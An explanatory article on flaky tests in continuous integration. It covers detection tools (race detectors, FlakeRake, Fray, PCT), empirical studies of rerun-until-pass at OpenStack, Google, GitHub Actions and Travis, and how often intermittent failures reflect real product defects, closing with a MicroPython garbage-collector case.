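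GitLab's guide explains how to trace a failure. The developer copies the seed from the log, reruns the tests in the same order, and uses a tool to narrow the list to the smallest combination that still fails. Because GitLab splits its large test suite among parallel jobs, and the split can change between runs, the developer also needs the list of files that ran in the failed job. The split can also hide a dependency, because a polluter doesn't affect its victim if they run in separate jobs.

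In a random order, test A comes before test B half the time, so five independent shuffles have a 3% chance of missing the cache bug. Tests that clear the cache, called cleaners, make the bug harder to find, because B then fails only if A runs before it and no cleaner runs between them. With c cleaners, the probability of this is 1/(c + 2) per shuffle, which is a half without cleaners, a third with one and a tenth with eight. With eight cleaners, it takes 29 shuffled runs to have a 95% chance of catching the bug.

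Shuffling can make rerun-until-pass worse if each rerun draws a new seed. Without cleaners, the cache bug then goes undetected in half of all attempts and has an 87.5% chance of going undetected in at least one of three. Rerunning with the recorded seed and the same list of tests reproduces the failure. But the seed controls only the order of the tests, not how threads interleave within a test.

A simpler check is to run each test twice in the same process. According to *NIODebugger*, this easily finds tests that change shared state they also depend on, and such tests can become order-dependent when someone adds another test. The check would miss the cache bug because test B sets the price to 8 both times and finds 8 in the cache on its second run.

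### Race detectors

A race detector can find some races even when the test passes. It looks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program determines which goes first. Programs normally impose an order with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time, or by having one thread wait for a signal from another.

*DR.FIX* (2025), a study of automatic race repair at Uber, describes Go's built-in race detector. The compiler adds instructions that record memory accesses, and a library called ThreadSanitizer looks for conflicting accesses with no enforced order. Its report gives the source line of each access and the function calls that led to it. Suppose the shop's counter is an ordinary variable in memory. If worker 1 finishes before worker 2 starts, the total is correct and the test passes, but the detector can still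 report the race because no lock forced that order. The detector may therefore catch a defect in most runs even if that defect makes only one ordinary run in 1,000 fail.

Detectors still depend on what happens during the run. According to Go's official *Data Race Detector* documentation, the detector can't find races in code that the tests don't execute. It can also miss a race in code that does run, depending on the interleaving. If worker 1 happens to release an unrelated lock just before worker 2 takes it, the lock orders their accesses on that run and the detector doesn't report the race. *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (2022), which examines more than 1,000 races at Uber, lists both limits as reasons its own collection may be incomplete.

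Uber runs its Go tests with the race detector every day. Over three years this uncovered more than 8,000 data races, and 5 to 15 new ones still appear daily, some in new code and some in old code that ran with a different interleaving. *Dynamic Data Race Detection in Go Code* explains why Uber doesn't run the detector on each pull request. The detector might miss a race when a developer introduces it, then report it during the check of a later, harmless change and block that change. The later change's author would be right to call this a false alarm about the change, but the race is real, and a rerun would leave it in the product.

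With the race detector on, a typical program also uses 5 to 10 times as much memory and takes 2 to 20 times as long to run, according to Go's documentation.

For the lost update, the detector's most important limit is that it can miss a race condition that involves no data race. A developer might respond to the detector's report by making each read and each write of the counter atomic, so that no other thread can interfere during either one. This removes the data race, and the detector stops reporting a problem. But worker 2 can still read the counter between worker 1's read and write, so an update can still be lost. To fix the bug, the developer has to protect the read and write together, with a lock around both or a single atomic operation that adds one.

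In *Fray*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) relied on this difference when they prepared a set of small test programs with known bugs. They removed the data races by marking the shared variables as volatile, the Java keyword that makes individual reads and writes safe, and the intended bugs remained. A detector like Go's also monitors only the memory of one program. If the counter were a row in a database and the two workers ran on different servers, the detector would not detect any conflict.

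### Inserted delays

A developer can make a rare interleaving common by pausing one thread at the right place. In the counter example, a pause of a few seconds between the read and the write gives the other worker time to read the same number, so the test fails almost every time. In a large program, it is hard to know where to put the pause.

Rahman and colleagues built a tool, FlakeRake, that automatically searches for the places where a pause makes a flaky test fail. It first runs the test five times and records every call to a Java function that can affect timing, such as taking a lock, reading the clock or using a network connection. It then adds pauses of up to five seconds at these calls. If the test fails, the tool removes half of the pauses at a time to find a smaller set that still causes the same failure. It then repeats the test five times with that set and keeps the result if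 at least three runs fail in the same way.

FlakeRake reproduced 136 of the 1,167 recorded failures, only slightly more than the 127 that rerunning whole suites reproduced. Its main advantage is reliability. When the researchers repeated each reproduction 100 times, 107 of the 136 failures occurred in more than half of the runs, and 93 in more than 99. With ordinary reruns, every failure occurred in less than half of the runs. In the logback test, a pause just before the email was sent caused the failure in all 10,000 runs. A developer who can make a test fail on demand needs only a few runs to check a fix, instead of the hundreds or thousands that a rare failure requires.

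About 80% of the known flaky tests never failed when the researchers reran the suites, so the low totals are weak evidence about delays themselves. The researchers attribute 472 of the failures they could not reproduce to temporary network or disk trouble, which no pause in the program can recreate. FlakeRake can also provoke failures that may never happen in practice. Of the 481 failures that only FlakeRake produced, 117 were timeouts, which is unsurprising because it adds five-second pauses.

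FlakeRake would probably miss the simplest form of the lost update, in which the counter is an ordinary variable. The code between the read and the write makes no call that affects timing, so FlakeRake has no place to pause. It does have one if the workers read and write the number through a network connection to a database.

Delays can also make a race harder to detect. In a trial on 20 tests, the researchers looked for a second pause that would make each test pass again, and found one for 12. Some of these tests failed because one thread read an object before another had written it, and the second pause made the reading thread wait longer. If the product has the same race, adding such a pause to the test lowers its failure rate but leaves customers exposed to the bug.

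### Controlled schedulers

The operating system normally controls when each thread runs. A controlled scheduler takes over, running one thread at a time and selecting the next at certain points, such as when a thread tries to acquire a lock. It can deliberately try many interleavings and record its choices, so a developer can replay a failure exactly. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that Amazon and Microsoft have used such schedulers on a large scale.

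Li and colleagues ran Fray, their scheduler for Java, on 2,664 existing tests from Kafka Streams, Lucene and Guava, three widely used open-source projects. Developers expected all the tests to pass, since they ran regularly in CI. With ten minutes per test for each search method, Fray found thread interleavings that made 371 of them fail. The researchers traced these failures to 18 distinct bugs, and the projects' developers had confirmed 16 of them by the time the paper appeared.

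One of the Kafka bugs had existed for about four years. Two threads could close the same data stream at once, and the second could try to mark it as closing after the first had marked it as closed. The state variable was volatile, so there was no data race on it. Tests that could trigger the failure already existed, but they kept passing in CI because the required interleaving was so rare.

A flaky failure appeared in Lucene in February 2024. Developers had to rely on ordinary reruns, and they tried several fixes without being able to reproduce it. It persisted for six months, until an interleaving recorded by Fray led them to the cause.

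On small test programs, Fray slowed each run by a median factor of about 3.2, which is a small slowdown compared with a race detector's. The number of runs adds more time, since the two most successful search methods needed an average of 190 and 82 attempts to make a test fail. Some of the failures are also unlikely to matter. Fray ignores the length of pauses, so it may explore a case where a ten-second wait ends before another thread has done anything. With one of these two methods, 204 of 363 failing tests depended on timers in this way, and some developers declined to fix these problems because they seemed so improbable.

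### A guaranteed chance of finding a race

An ordinary rerun has no guaranteed minimum chance of triggering a race, but a randomized scheduler can provide one. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) proved such a minimum for probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*. That minimum depends on the bug's depth d, which is the smallest number of ordering conditions that guarantee the failure. The lost update has depth 2 because each worker must read before the other writes.

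PCT gives each thread a random priority and always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. It also picks d - 1 random steps at which the running thread drops to a low priority. For a program with n threads and k steps, each run finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least

1 / (n × k^(d-1)).

With two threads, 1,000 steps and a depth of 2, the minimum chance is 1/(2 × 1,000), or 1 in 2,000. In the counter example, worker 1 has the higher priority half the time, and its priority must then drop between its read and its write, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance if only one step will do. These multiply to give the minimum. The bug can also occur with the workers' roles exchanged, so the actual chance is 1 in 1,000. Burckhardt and colleagues found that PCT often does better than its guarantee because many bugs can be triggered in more than one way.

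Unlike an ordinary rerun's chance of finding the bug, the probability of 1 in 2,000 holds however quiet the machine is. The scheduler also makes new random choices on every run, so the runs are independent, as the earlier formulas require. At the guaranteed minimum, 5,990 runs give a 95% chance of finding the bug. The minimum falls quickly for more complicated bugs. With the same two threads and 1,000 steps, it is 1 in 2 million for a depth of 3. Burckhardt and colleagues therefore count only operations that coordinate threads, such as taking a lock, which makes k much smaller than the number of instructions.

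Despite its guarantee, PCT is not the most effective method in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared several schedulers on 75 program variants, each with 20 artificially inserted bugs, and gave every tool five hours per variant. PCT found 413 or 489 of the 1,500 bugs, depending on its settings, while a scheduler that chose the next thread at random found 439. The best existing scheduler found 731.

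The researchers' own tool, REINS, found 769. It uses an AI agent to read the code, suggest how threads might interfere, and write down the few ordering conditions that would cause a failure. The scheduler enforces these conditions and makes all other choices at random. The small gain took a lot of computation, as the agent processed up to 153 million input tokens (pieces of text) for a single program variant.

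Even the best tool found only about half of the bugs, partly because every program ran with one fixed input and some bugs needed different data. No scheduler can expose a race in code that the test's input never reaches. REINS also detects only crashes, failed assertions and hangs, so it would miss a lost order if no test checked the total.

### Deterministic simulation

Controlled schedulers don't control every source of variation. Fray, for instance, can replay the clock readings from a failed run but not its random numbers or file operations. Deterministic simulation controls more of them by running the program against a simulated clock, network and disk, with one seed that determines every event. A developer can then test what happens if a server crashes halfway through a payment, and can repeat any failure exactly from its seed.

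The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs across many machines, test it this way. They wrote it in their own extension of C++, which lets a simulated cluster run in one process. The main drawback of this method is that all code that uses time, the network or the disk has to go through interfaces that the simulator can replace. A team can add shuffled tests or a race detector to an existing product fairly easily, but may have to rewrite much of the product to use simulation. The simulator can also miss a bug if it models a disk or network as more reliable than the real one.

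## How common is rerunning until a check passes, and why do teams do it?

Teams rerun failed checks mainly because many failures have nothing to do with the code change. In 2016, Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests had some flakiness. Of the switches from passing to failing that Google's CI system found after changes merged, about 84% involved a flaky test.

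A flaky test can fail because someone broke the code, so a switch from passing to failing isn't always a false alarm. According to Micco, developers at Google quite often ignored real failures in flaky tests because they had seen so many false ones. Google (2016) told a reader in the comments on the post that it kept no accurate count of how many flaky tests had a real defect behind them.

Micco's figures also suggest why a team can't require every test to pass on the first attempt. In an average project with 1,000 tests, he expected about 15 to fail on any attempt. Suppose these failures come from 160 flaky tests (16% of 1,000), each of which fails 9.4% of the time, independently of the others. All the tests would then pass together less than once in a million attempts, so a team that allowed only one attempt would almost never merge a change. If each failed test gets two more tries, a correct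 change passes 88% of the time. Real flakiness is less evenly spread, so many projects would have passed on a single attempt much more often than this calculation implies.

Google also couldn't expect to solve the problem soon by fixing tests, because developers added new flakiness about as fast as they removed it. In a later post, Google counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in one week, less than 2% of its tests. This doesn't show that flakiness had fallen from 16%, because a test that fails once every few months will usually pass every run in a given week.

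*Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that investigating flaky failures cost Microsoft about $7.2 million for a single product. It also cites a GitHub analysis in which one commit in 11 had at least one failure caused by a flaky test, and a Google figure of 2% to 16% of computing resources spent on rerunning flaky tests.

### Ten years of rechecks at OpenStack

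OpenStack is a large collection of open-source programs for running cloud services. Its contributors can repeat a failed check by posting a comment with the word "recheck". In *Repeated Builds During Code Review*, Maipradit, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 66,932 code reviews, each covering one proposed change, from August 2012 to June 2022 in four of OpenStack's most active projects. At least one build failed in 41,868 of the reviews, and in 55% of these someone asked for a recheck without changing the code.

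Developers rechecked 36,783 patch sets after a failure, about a quarter of those that failed. Of the rechecked patch sets, 42% had a pass as their last result.

| Result after rechecking | Patch sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one recheck | 8,965 | 24% |
| Passed after several rechecks | 6,517 | 18% |
| Still failing after one recheck | 12,063 | 33% |
| Still failing after several rechecks | 9,238 | 25% |

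Developers rechecked 15,755 patch sets more than once, and 41% of those ended with a pass. The average was about two rechecks per patch set, but one patch set had 226. Maipradit and colleagues note that developers often submit reviews with so many rechecks to test the CI jobs themselves.

Developers rechecked only 3% of the 80,428 patch sets whose builds had all succeeded, and in more than half of these cases the check included tests that could not block the change. Developers were therefore likely to rerun a check that had failed falsely but very unlikely to rerun one that had passed by luck.

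The rechecks used 187.4 years of computing time over the decade, and developers waited a total of 16.8 years for the results. Maipradit and colleagues consider a recheck justifiable only if the first one turns the failure into a pass. By that definition, 170.6 of the computing years were wasted. They estimate that this waste would cost about $1.08 million at the prices of CircleCI, a commercial CI provider, or $39 for each of the 27,818 patch sets involved. The low cost per patch set helps explain why developers recheck, since an hour spent reading logs could easily cost a company more than $39. But the estimate assumes a small machine and leaves out the cost of waiting.

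The definition of waste also handles intermittent bugs oddly. Suppose a patch set contains a race condition that makes the check fail half the time. If the first recheck passes, the study counts that recheck as justifiable, on the assumption that the CI system was at fault rather than the code. The recheck counts as waste if it fails and the developer gives up, even though the check kept a bug out. The 6,517 patch sets that passed only after several rechecks deserve the most suspicion, unless a long outage caused the repeated failures.

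Even when an OpenStack change has passed on a recheck and reviewers have approved it, a service called Zuul runs the tests again and merges the change only if they pass. If they fail, the change has to pass the earlier check again before another merge attempt, as Xiao and colleagues describe. If both stages run the same tests and the runs are independent, a bug that fails half the time has a 25% chance of passing both. A developer who starts this sequence up to six times still has an 82% chance of getting the bug in, compared with 98% if one pass in six attempts were enough.

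Rechecking has continued since the study ended. From June 2023 to June 2024, Xiao and colleagues collected 29,175 reviews from 649 OpenStack projects and found 29,911 failed builds where another build of the same patch set succeeded. These flaky builds came from 400 projects.

### GitHub Actions and Travis CI

Reruns are less common across open-source projects in general. Ge and Zhang collected about 4.9 million builds from the 1,960 Java projects in their study between September 2023 and August 2024, and found that 3.2% had more than one attempt. Two-thirds of these counted as reruns only because GitHub holds back builds from first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them. Excluding them leaves 52,610 rerun builds, or about 1.1% of the total.

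In 67.73% of the 52,610 builds, at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code. These flaky builds occurred in 1,005 projects, just over half of those studied. The 67.73% can't be compared directly with OpenStack's 42%, because Ge and Zhang count a build as flaky if any job changed its result, even if another job kept failing. For the OpenStack figure, Maipradit and colleagues required the last result from every CI system that repeated the check to be a pass.

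For 10,406 of the flaky builds, the result changed only after more than one rerun, and in extreme cases it took 20. Developers reran 12,945 builds at least twice, so at least 80% of these eventually changed their result. The share could be this high because developers kept rerunning a job until it passed. It could also be this high because they had good reasons to think a failure was temporary, or because they waited until someone had added a missing label or renewed an expired password. Ge and Zhang's data don't show why developers reran the builds.

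Rerun builds took a median of 2 hours from the start of the first attempt to the end of the last, compared with about 2 minutes for builds that nobody reran. Some of that time was idle, such as when a developer left a build overnight and reran it the next morning. The reruns also used more than 31.6 years of computing time.

Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues (2020) found in *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* that developers on Travis CI, an older service, restarted at least 1.72% of 3.3 million builds in late 2019. Of the restarted builds, 46.77% went from failing to passing. The Travis restart rate is higher than the GitHub Actions rate without approvals, although Ge and Zhang describe their 3.2%, which includes approvals, as nearly twice the Travis figure.

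Durieux and colleagues had to record builds as they happened because Travis CI overwrote the original result and log whenever someone restarted a build. Anyone who looked at the history later would have seen only a single successful run. GitHub Actions keeps a separate record of each attempt, so a reviewer can at least see that a check failed before it passed.

On Travis, as at OpenStack, developers reran failures more often than passes. They restarted 4.7% of builds that had failed or stopped with an error, but only 0.4% of builds that had passed. About 7% of the restarted passing builds did not pass again. Durieux and colleagues couldn't work out why anyone had restarted them, so these builds may not be typical of passing builds.

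All three studies measure how many results changed on rerun and how much time the reruns took. The researchers did not track which accepted code changes later turned out to contain defects. To measure the harm, they would have needed to compare later bug reports or reversals for code changes that passed after a failure with those for code changes that passed the first time. A high share of changed results fits equally well with reruns that harmlessly clear false alarms and with reruns that regularly let in intermittent bugs.

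### Why developers rerun before they investigate

OpenStack has long told contributors not to rerun failed checks ("recheck") without investigating. Its *Testing (QA and CI)* says a developer will want to recheck just to see what happens, but adds "please DO NOT DO THAT". The developer should first read the logs, initially suspecting the patch, and then give a reason with the request, such as "recheck nova timed out waiting for glance". The best reason is a known bug's number, because it shows the community which problems block the most people. If the cause is still unclear, the developer may request a recheck to get another data point.

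Maipradit and colleagues surveyed developers who had used the command and received 24 valid answers from 936 invitations. That is too few to represent the community, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Nineteen of the 24 knew the guidelines, yet 58% said they recheck half or three-quarters of failed CI jobs.

Teams rerun checks partly because diagnosis is slow. Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, studied seven projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They searched developers' comments for words such as "unrelated" and found 10,316 build failures that developers had probably judged unrelated to their changes. The median time between the failure notice and that comment ranged from 2.4 to 8.4 hours across the projects. In one case from Hive, developers took about 19 hours to confirm that the failed tests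 had nothing to do with their change. These intervals include sleep and other work, so the actual effort was smaller, but clicking a button to rerun the tests takes only seconds.

Huang and colleagues define an unrelated failure as one with a lasting cause outside the change, such as a fault that another developer introduced earlier. This definition excludes flaky tests. Rerunning doesn't clear an unrelated failure until someone removes the cause, so such failures may account for some of the OpenStack patch sets that kept failing. Rerunning is also a poor way to find out who is responsible, because a developer whose check fails three times in a row may blame the change for a fault that was already there.

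Some developers rerun failed tests because they don't know how to investigate the failures. A contributor who had confronted people about their rechecks wrote on the OpenStack mailing list in 2024 that the most common answer was that they "don't know how to debug this stuff". OpenStack's integration tests start several services at once, and the cause of a failure may be in any of them. Maipradit and colleagues found that 60 of the 100 test jobs that most often changed from failing to passing after a recheck were integration tests. Some survey respondents said these tests are hard to repeat on a developer's own machine.

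In other cases the developer can find the cause but can't remove it. The flakiest test in the data of Xiao and colleagues failed 201 times across 16 OpenStack projects. It checks that a virtual machine can still use an attached disk in rescue mode, and the bug report describes a problem detaching the disk afterwards. Developers suspected a change in Libvirt, a separate program that manages virtual machines. A contributor to an unrelated project who hits this failure can report it, but several survey respondents expected no quick response to such reports. One said any action would usually take days to weeks, whereas a recheck may get the contributor's own change merged the same afternoon.

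OpenStack has had some success in getting people to give reasons for rechecks. A contributor on its mailing list began counting "bare rechecks" (requests with no explanation) and asking teams to reduce them. The contributor reported that most teams had become quite good at this, although one team, OpenStack-Helm, had given no reason for any of its 41 rechecks in the latest 30 days. But a written reason doesn't prove that anyone read the logs. The official guide warns that comments like "recheck - unrelated failure" are hardly better than no reason at all.

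Seven survey respondents wanted OpenStack to rerun only the jobs that had failed, which would save computing time but make the rule more lenient.

### What test tools do with a pass after a failure

Large projects such as SAP HANA and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, have their own rules for rerunning tests. Smaller teams can get automatic reruns by changing a setting in a standard test tool, such as Maven Surefire for Java or cargo-nextest for Rust.

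| | Maven Surefire | cargo-nextest |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reruns unless the team changes the setting | None | None |
| What the tool reruns | Failed tests, until they pass or the limit is reached | Failed tests, up to a chosen number of retries |
| Default verdict on a test that fails and then passes | Flaky, and the build succeeds | Flaky, and the test counts as passing |
| Setting that can turn this into a failure | `failOnFlakeCount`, since version 3.0.0-M6 | `flaky-result = "fail"`, since version 0.9.131 |

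Both tools rerun tests only if a team enables reruns, and then they apply rerun-until-pass by default. The same is true of *Flaky Test Handler*, a plugin for the widely used CI server Jenkins. It can rerun failed tests through Surefire and marks the build as successful if the only problem tests are flaky.

The tools do keep evidence of the failure. Apache Maven's *Rerun Failing Tests* explains that Surefire prints the number of flaky tests at the end of its summary and saves the error message from each failed run in its report. But a rule that merges every successful build doesn't require anyone to read the report. The recorded running time for a flaky test is also from its last, successful run, which can hide a slowdown that made an earlier run time out.

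Since version 3.6.0, Surefire has run all the tests once before rerunning the failed ones. This gives a brief network fault time to clear, but the rerun may also happen when the machine is less busy, and some race conditions rarely appear then. With nextest, a team can set the delay between retries and make it increase with each one.

The setting that fails a build for flakiness came from a user's request to Apache Maven. The user pointed out that without reruns a team can't tell a real failure from a flaky one, but that with reruns the build succeeds by default and there is "no pressure to fix the flakes". The user wanted the tool to rerun the test for information but still fail the build. Surefire now does this if the number of flaky tests exceeds a limit the team chooses, and teams can set cargo-nextest to do it for any flaky test.

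If a team fails every build with a flaky test, it accepts the same changes as it would without reruns, so false alarms block correct changes again. The reruns then affect only what developers learn about the failure. Setting a higher limit in Surefire is a compromise, but the limit applies regardless of which tests were flaky, so a build with one flaky test in the payment code passes, while a build with several harmless timeouts may fail.

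## How often is an intermittent failure a real defect?

The best available estimates come from flaky tests that developers later repaired. In Apache's open-source projects, about 22% of these repairs uncovered a bug in the product. The figure for SAP HANA is 6%, but it is probably too low because of how the researchers labelled the causes.

Three kinds of evidence can help estimate how often an intermittent failure is a real defect. The location of a fix shows what the developer thought was wrong, since a developer who finds a product bug normally edits the product code. A root-cause label such as "timeout" or "concurrency" describes how a failure happened, but often doesn't show whether the test or the product was at fault. Crash reports after release show whether users had problems, but they rarely show whether the same fault had made a test fail.

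### Where developers made the repair

Luo and colleagues could assign a cause to 161 repairs of flaky tests in Apache projects. In 38 of them (24%), developers changed the product code as well as the test, and about 36 of those 38 (94%) fixed a bug in the product. Product bugs were therefore fixed in about 22% of the 161 repairs.

Some of these bugs made the product give the same wrong answer every time, but a flaky test only sometimes exposed them. Suppose a shop miscalculates the discount on every order of exactly 40 euros, and a test tries one random whole amount from 1 to 100 on each run. The test will fail about once in 100 runs, and a rerun will almost certainly pass, but every customer with a 40-euro order gets the wrong discount.

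A change to the product doesn't prove that the product had a defect. In a few cases, the code could behave in several correct ways, and developers made it more predictable, which also makes tests easier to write.

Counting repairs by location can also mistake a product bug for a faulty test. This error is harder to spot than the opposite one, because a developer can silence a real bug by editing only the test. In six of the 19 order-dependent cases, the tests shared data that belonged to the product code. The most common repair across all 19 was to set up or clean up the shared state around a test, which would hide a product bug like the shop's outdated prices.

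Luo and colleagues also left out 27 repairs that they couldn't understand. If none of those involved a product bug, the share falls to 19%, and if all of them did, it rises to 34%. They had already excluded 274 commits, some because they concerned the product code rather than a test, and others because a keyword matched by accident, as in a username containing "flak". The sample may therefore miss intermittent bugs that developers fixed without mentioning a test.

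The share of repairs that fix product bugs can also differ from the share of failures that product bugs cause. Suppose a team repairs ten flaky tests. Two each failed once in 1,000 runs because of product bugs, and eight each failed once in 50 runs because of faults in the tests themselves. Product bugs account for 20% of the repairs but only 1.2% of the failures. If the failure rates were swapped, product bugs would account for 83% of the failures.

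A product bug can also predate the change under test, as the old data races at Uber did. Of the 161 tests, 126 had been flaky from the start. For the 152 tests with a known history, the average time to repair was 388 days, long enough for one fault to hold up many unrelated changes.

*Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) examined flaky tests from the issue tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to the summary in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, the two most common causes were again asynchronous waiting and concurrency. The third, in 40 of 234 cases (17%), was a test that accepted too narrow a range of results. The natural fix is to widen the range, but someone first has to decide whether the product may return the values that the test rejected.

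The same summary lists a Microsoft study, *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-scale Industrial Setting* by Lam, Godefroid and colleagues (2019), among those that identify concurrency as a major cause. Concurrency is also the least helpful cause for locating the fault, as the reports from SAP HANA show.

### Root causes at SAP HANA

The SAP HANA researchers collected 559 flaky-test reports that developers had marked as fixed over 34 months between 2023 and 2025. SAP's CI service automatically reruns a failing test three times so that a flaky failure doesn't hold up a change. Reruns may therefore have cleared many of these failures, but someone still thought the faults worth recording.

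HANA has two main kinds of test. Unit tests call the database's C++ code directly and usually take a few seconds. System tests send queries to a running database and can take hours.

| Root cause | System tests (439 reports) | Unit tests (108 reports) | All 559 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | 85 (19%) | 42 (39%) | 130 (23%) |
| Timeout | 77 (18%) | 8 (7%) | 87 (16%) |
| Test too strict about order or exact wording | 49 (11%) | 7 (6%) | 57 (10%) |
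| Defect in the tested application | 35 (8%) | 1 (1%) | 36 (6%) |
| Memory management | 9 (2%) | 4 (4%) | 13 (2%) |

(The last column includes 12 reports that concern both kinds of test.)

Three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, read the reports and assigned the causes. Each model labelled every report five times, and its answer counted only if it chose the same label at least four times. The researchers then took the majority label. In 55 cases only two models' answers counted and they disagreed, so a person decided.

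To check the labels, the researchers compared them with those that people had given to 50 of the reports. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

The kappa between the models' labels and the people's was 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With the mix of causes in this study, two labellers would agree by chance on roughly 12% of reports, so the models and the people chose the same label about two-thirds of the time. Most disagreements involved reports that fitted more than one category. Kappa was 0.50 before the researchers gave the models rules for common overlaps.

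Those overlaps make the 6% hard to interpret. Each report gets only one label, but a race condition in the database itself fits both "concurrency" and "defect in the tested application", because the definition of concurrency covers deadlocks, timing problems and badly coordinated threads wherever they occur. The models also had to choose concurrency over memory management if a race had led to the memory error, which may move more product bugs into the concurrency row.

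Developers had left the field describing the repair empty in 27% of the reports, so the models often lacked the information needed to decide. If the labels did separate product faults from test faults, only one of the 108 unit-test reports would involve a product defect. That is hard to believe, because HANA does much of its work in parallel and 42 of those reports concern concurrency. But SAP also runs its tests in parallel, so some of the 42 faults may well be in the tests.

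The share of product defects is 6% if none of the 130 concurrency reports involved a product bug, and 30% if all of them did. Among the Apache repairs, 10 of 32 concurrency cases originated in the product. The same proportion at SAP would add about 41 reports and bring the share to 14%. This estimate is rough because SAP's C++ database may differ greatly from the mostly Java Apache projects. The share could also exceed 30%, because a query that has become slower can appear in the reports as a timeout.

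Concurrency accounts for 35% of the 127 reports linked to more than one test and about 20% of the others. A race in code that several tests share would produce this pattern, which weakly hints at defects in the database, but the shared code could just as easily belong to the testing tools.

### Crash reports from Firefox

Rahman and Rigby (2018), in *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, compared the test results for builds (compiled versions) of Firefox with the number of crash reports associated with each build. Builds that passed all their tests had a median of two crash reports. The other groups had far more, both among Beta builds, which volunteers try out early, and among Production builds for the general public.

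| Test results for the build | Median crash reports, Beta | Median crash reports, Production |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failing test | 508 | 291 |
| A flaky test, which both passed and failed on the build | 514 | 234 |
| A failing test that had also failed frequently in the past | 585 | 780 |

Builds with flaky tests resemble builds with failing tests much more than they resemble builds that passed every test. If nearly all flaky failures were false alarms, and the builds were otherwise alike, the flaky builds should resemble the passing ones. Rahman and Rigby conclude that ignoring test failures is related to a dramatic increase in crashes.

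The builds probably differed in other ways, though. These are crash reports per build, not crashes per user or per hour of use. Suppose two builds each crash once in 10,000 hours. If people use one for 20,000 hours and the other for 5 million, they will send 2 reports about the first and 500 about the second. Developers may also test the widely used build more often. A test that fails 1% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in 10 runs and a 63% chance in 100. The widely used build would then have more flaky failures and more crash reports, even if no defect caused both.

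The difference of more than a hundredfold between passing builds and the rest is suspicious, because it could easily mean that hardly anyone used most of the passing builds. Large code changes could also raise both numbers, since they break more tests and introduce more crashes, even if the flaky test is in an unrelated part of the browser.

Comparing flaky builds with failing builds avoids some of these problems, but the two groups may contain many of the same builds, because a build on which a flaky test failed also has a failing test. Their medians would then be similar whatever caused the flaky failures.

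A more convincing study would compare crashes per hour of use among builds with the same number of test runs. It would also check whether the crashes happened in the code the flaky test runs. Even then, it would miss defects that give wrong results without crashing, such as one that charges a customer twice.

### A rare failure in MicroPython

MicroPython is a version of Python for small devices. Like ordinary Python, it has a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs. The collector must not free or damage data that a thread is still using, and the test *thread_gc1.py* checks that it can run safely inside threads. Each thread fills a small block of memory with numbers and runs the collector. The test should report True, but occasionally it reports False.

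George (2016), in *Disable thread_gc1.py test on Travis*, disabled the test on one CI service in the year he wrote it because of "reliability issues (cause unknown at this time)". Nine years later, AJMansfield (2025), in *Skip unreliable test in Github CI*, called it a constant source of spurious failures. In a sample of 25 recent CI runs, 14 had failed, 13 of them because of this test. The project merged AJMansfield's proposal to skip it on four CI jobs, those for macOS and three emulated processors.

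In *thread_gc1.py intermittent failure on CI*, the contributor andrewleech examined 575 runs over 14 months in February 2026. The thread_gc1.py test accounted for about 62 of the 103 failed runs. The contributor concluded that the failures suggested a race condition involving the garbage collector and that "the test is correctly detecting a real bug".

The two contributors disagree less than it seems. AJMansfield counted a failure as genuine only if the pull request under test might have caused it. Only one of the 14 failures qualified, because its pull request changed threading code, which gives the reported 7% chance that a failure was the pull request's fault. A race that has been in the collector for years produces only false alarms by that measure, because no current pull request introduced it. If andrewleech is right about the cause, about 60% of the failed runs in the larger sample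 came from a real defect in the product.

Nobody had found the faulty code, so the diagnosis rested on the pattern of failures. Races in this collector are plausible. A race detector reported one in the step that marks memory still in use when jepler ran the tests of CircuitPython, a project derived from MicroPython (jepler, 2019, *-fsanitize=thread error in circuitpython's unix testsuite*). That report doesn't show that the same race makes `thread_gc1.py` fail.

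In the same week, andrewleech opened a pull request that added automatic reruns for eight known flaky tests. andrewleech used generative AI tools to create it and noted that a human had checked the code. CI for the main version of MicroPython was failing about 18% of the time, and andrewleech argued that contributors had become so used to this that they ignored failures, including real ones. The pull request also restored most of the tests that some jobs had skipped, including `thread_gc1.py`. andrewleech acknowledged that accepting any pass could hide a test that had become "intermittently broken", and limited that risk by keeping the list short and giving a reason for each entry.

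The project merged the pull request, but public accounts of what it does conflict. According to its description, CI reruns a listed test up to twice after a failure and accepts the first pass. In bug reports opened two days later, andrewleech wrote that the pull request ignores such failures, so developers can see them but they can't block a change.

For a failure this rare, allowing three attempts has almost the same effect as ignoring the failure. andrewleech estimated that the test fails in about 1.3% of executions across the eight jobs that run it. At that rate, it would make about 10% of CI runs fail with one attempt per job, but only about one in 57,000 with three independent attempts. If a later change made the race ten times as common, so that the test failed 13% of the time, one attempt per job would catch this in 67% of runs, and the rerun rule would catch it in less than 2%. If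 a change broke the collector completely and the test always failed, reruns would still block the change, while a rule that ignores the failure would let it in.

The merge did not fix the bug, and on 19 March 2026 the report on `thread_gc1.py` was still open, with a note that someone should fix the underlying problem. This is better than skipping the test, as happened in 2025, because CI now runs it on every job and developers can record its failures in the tracker.

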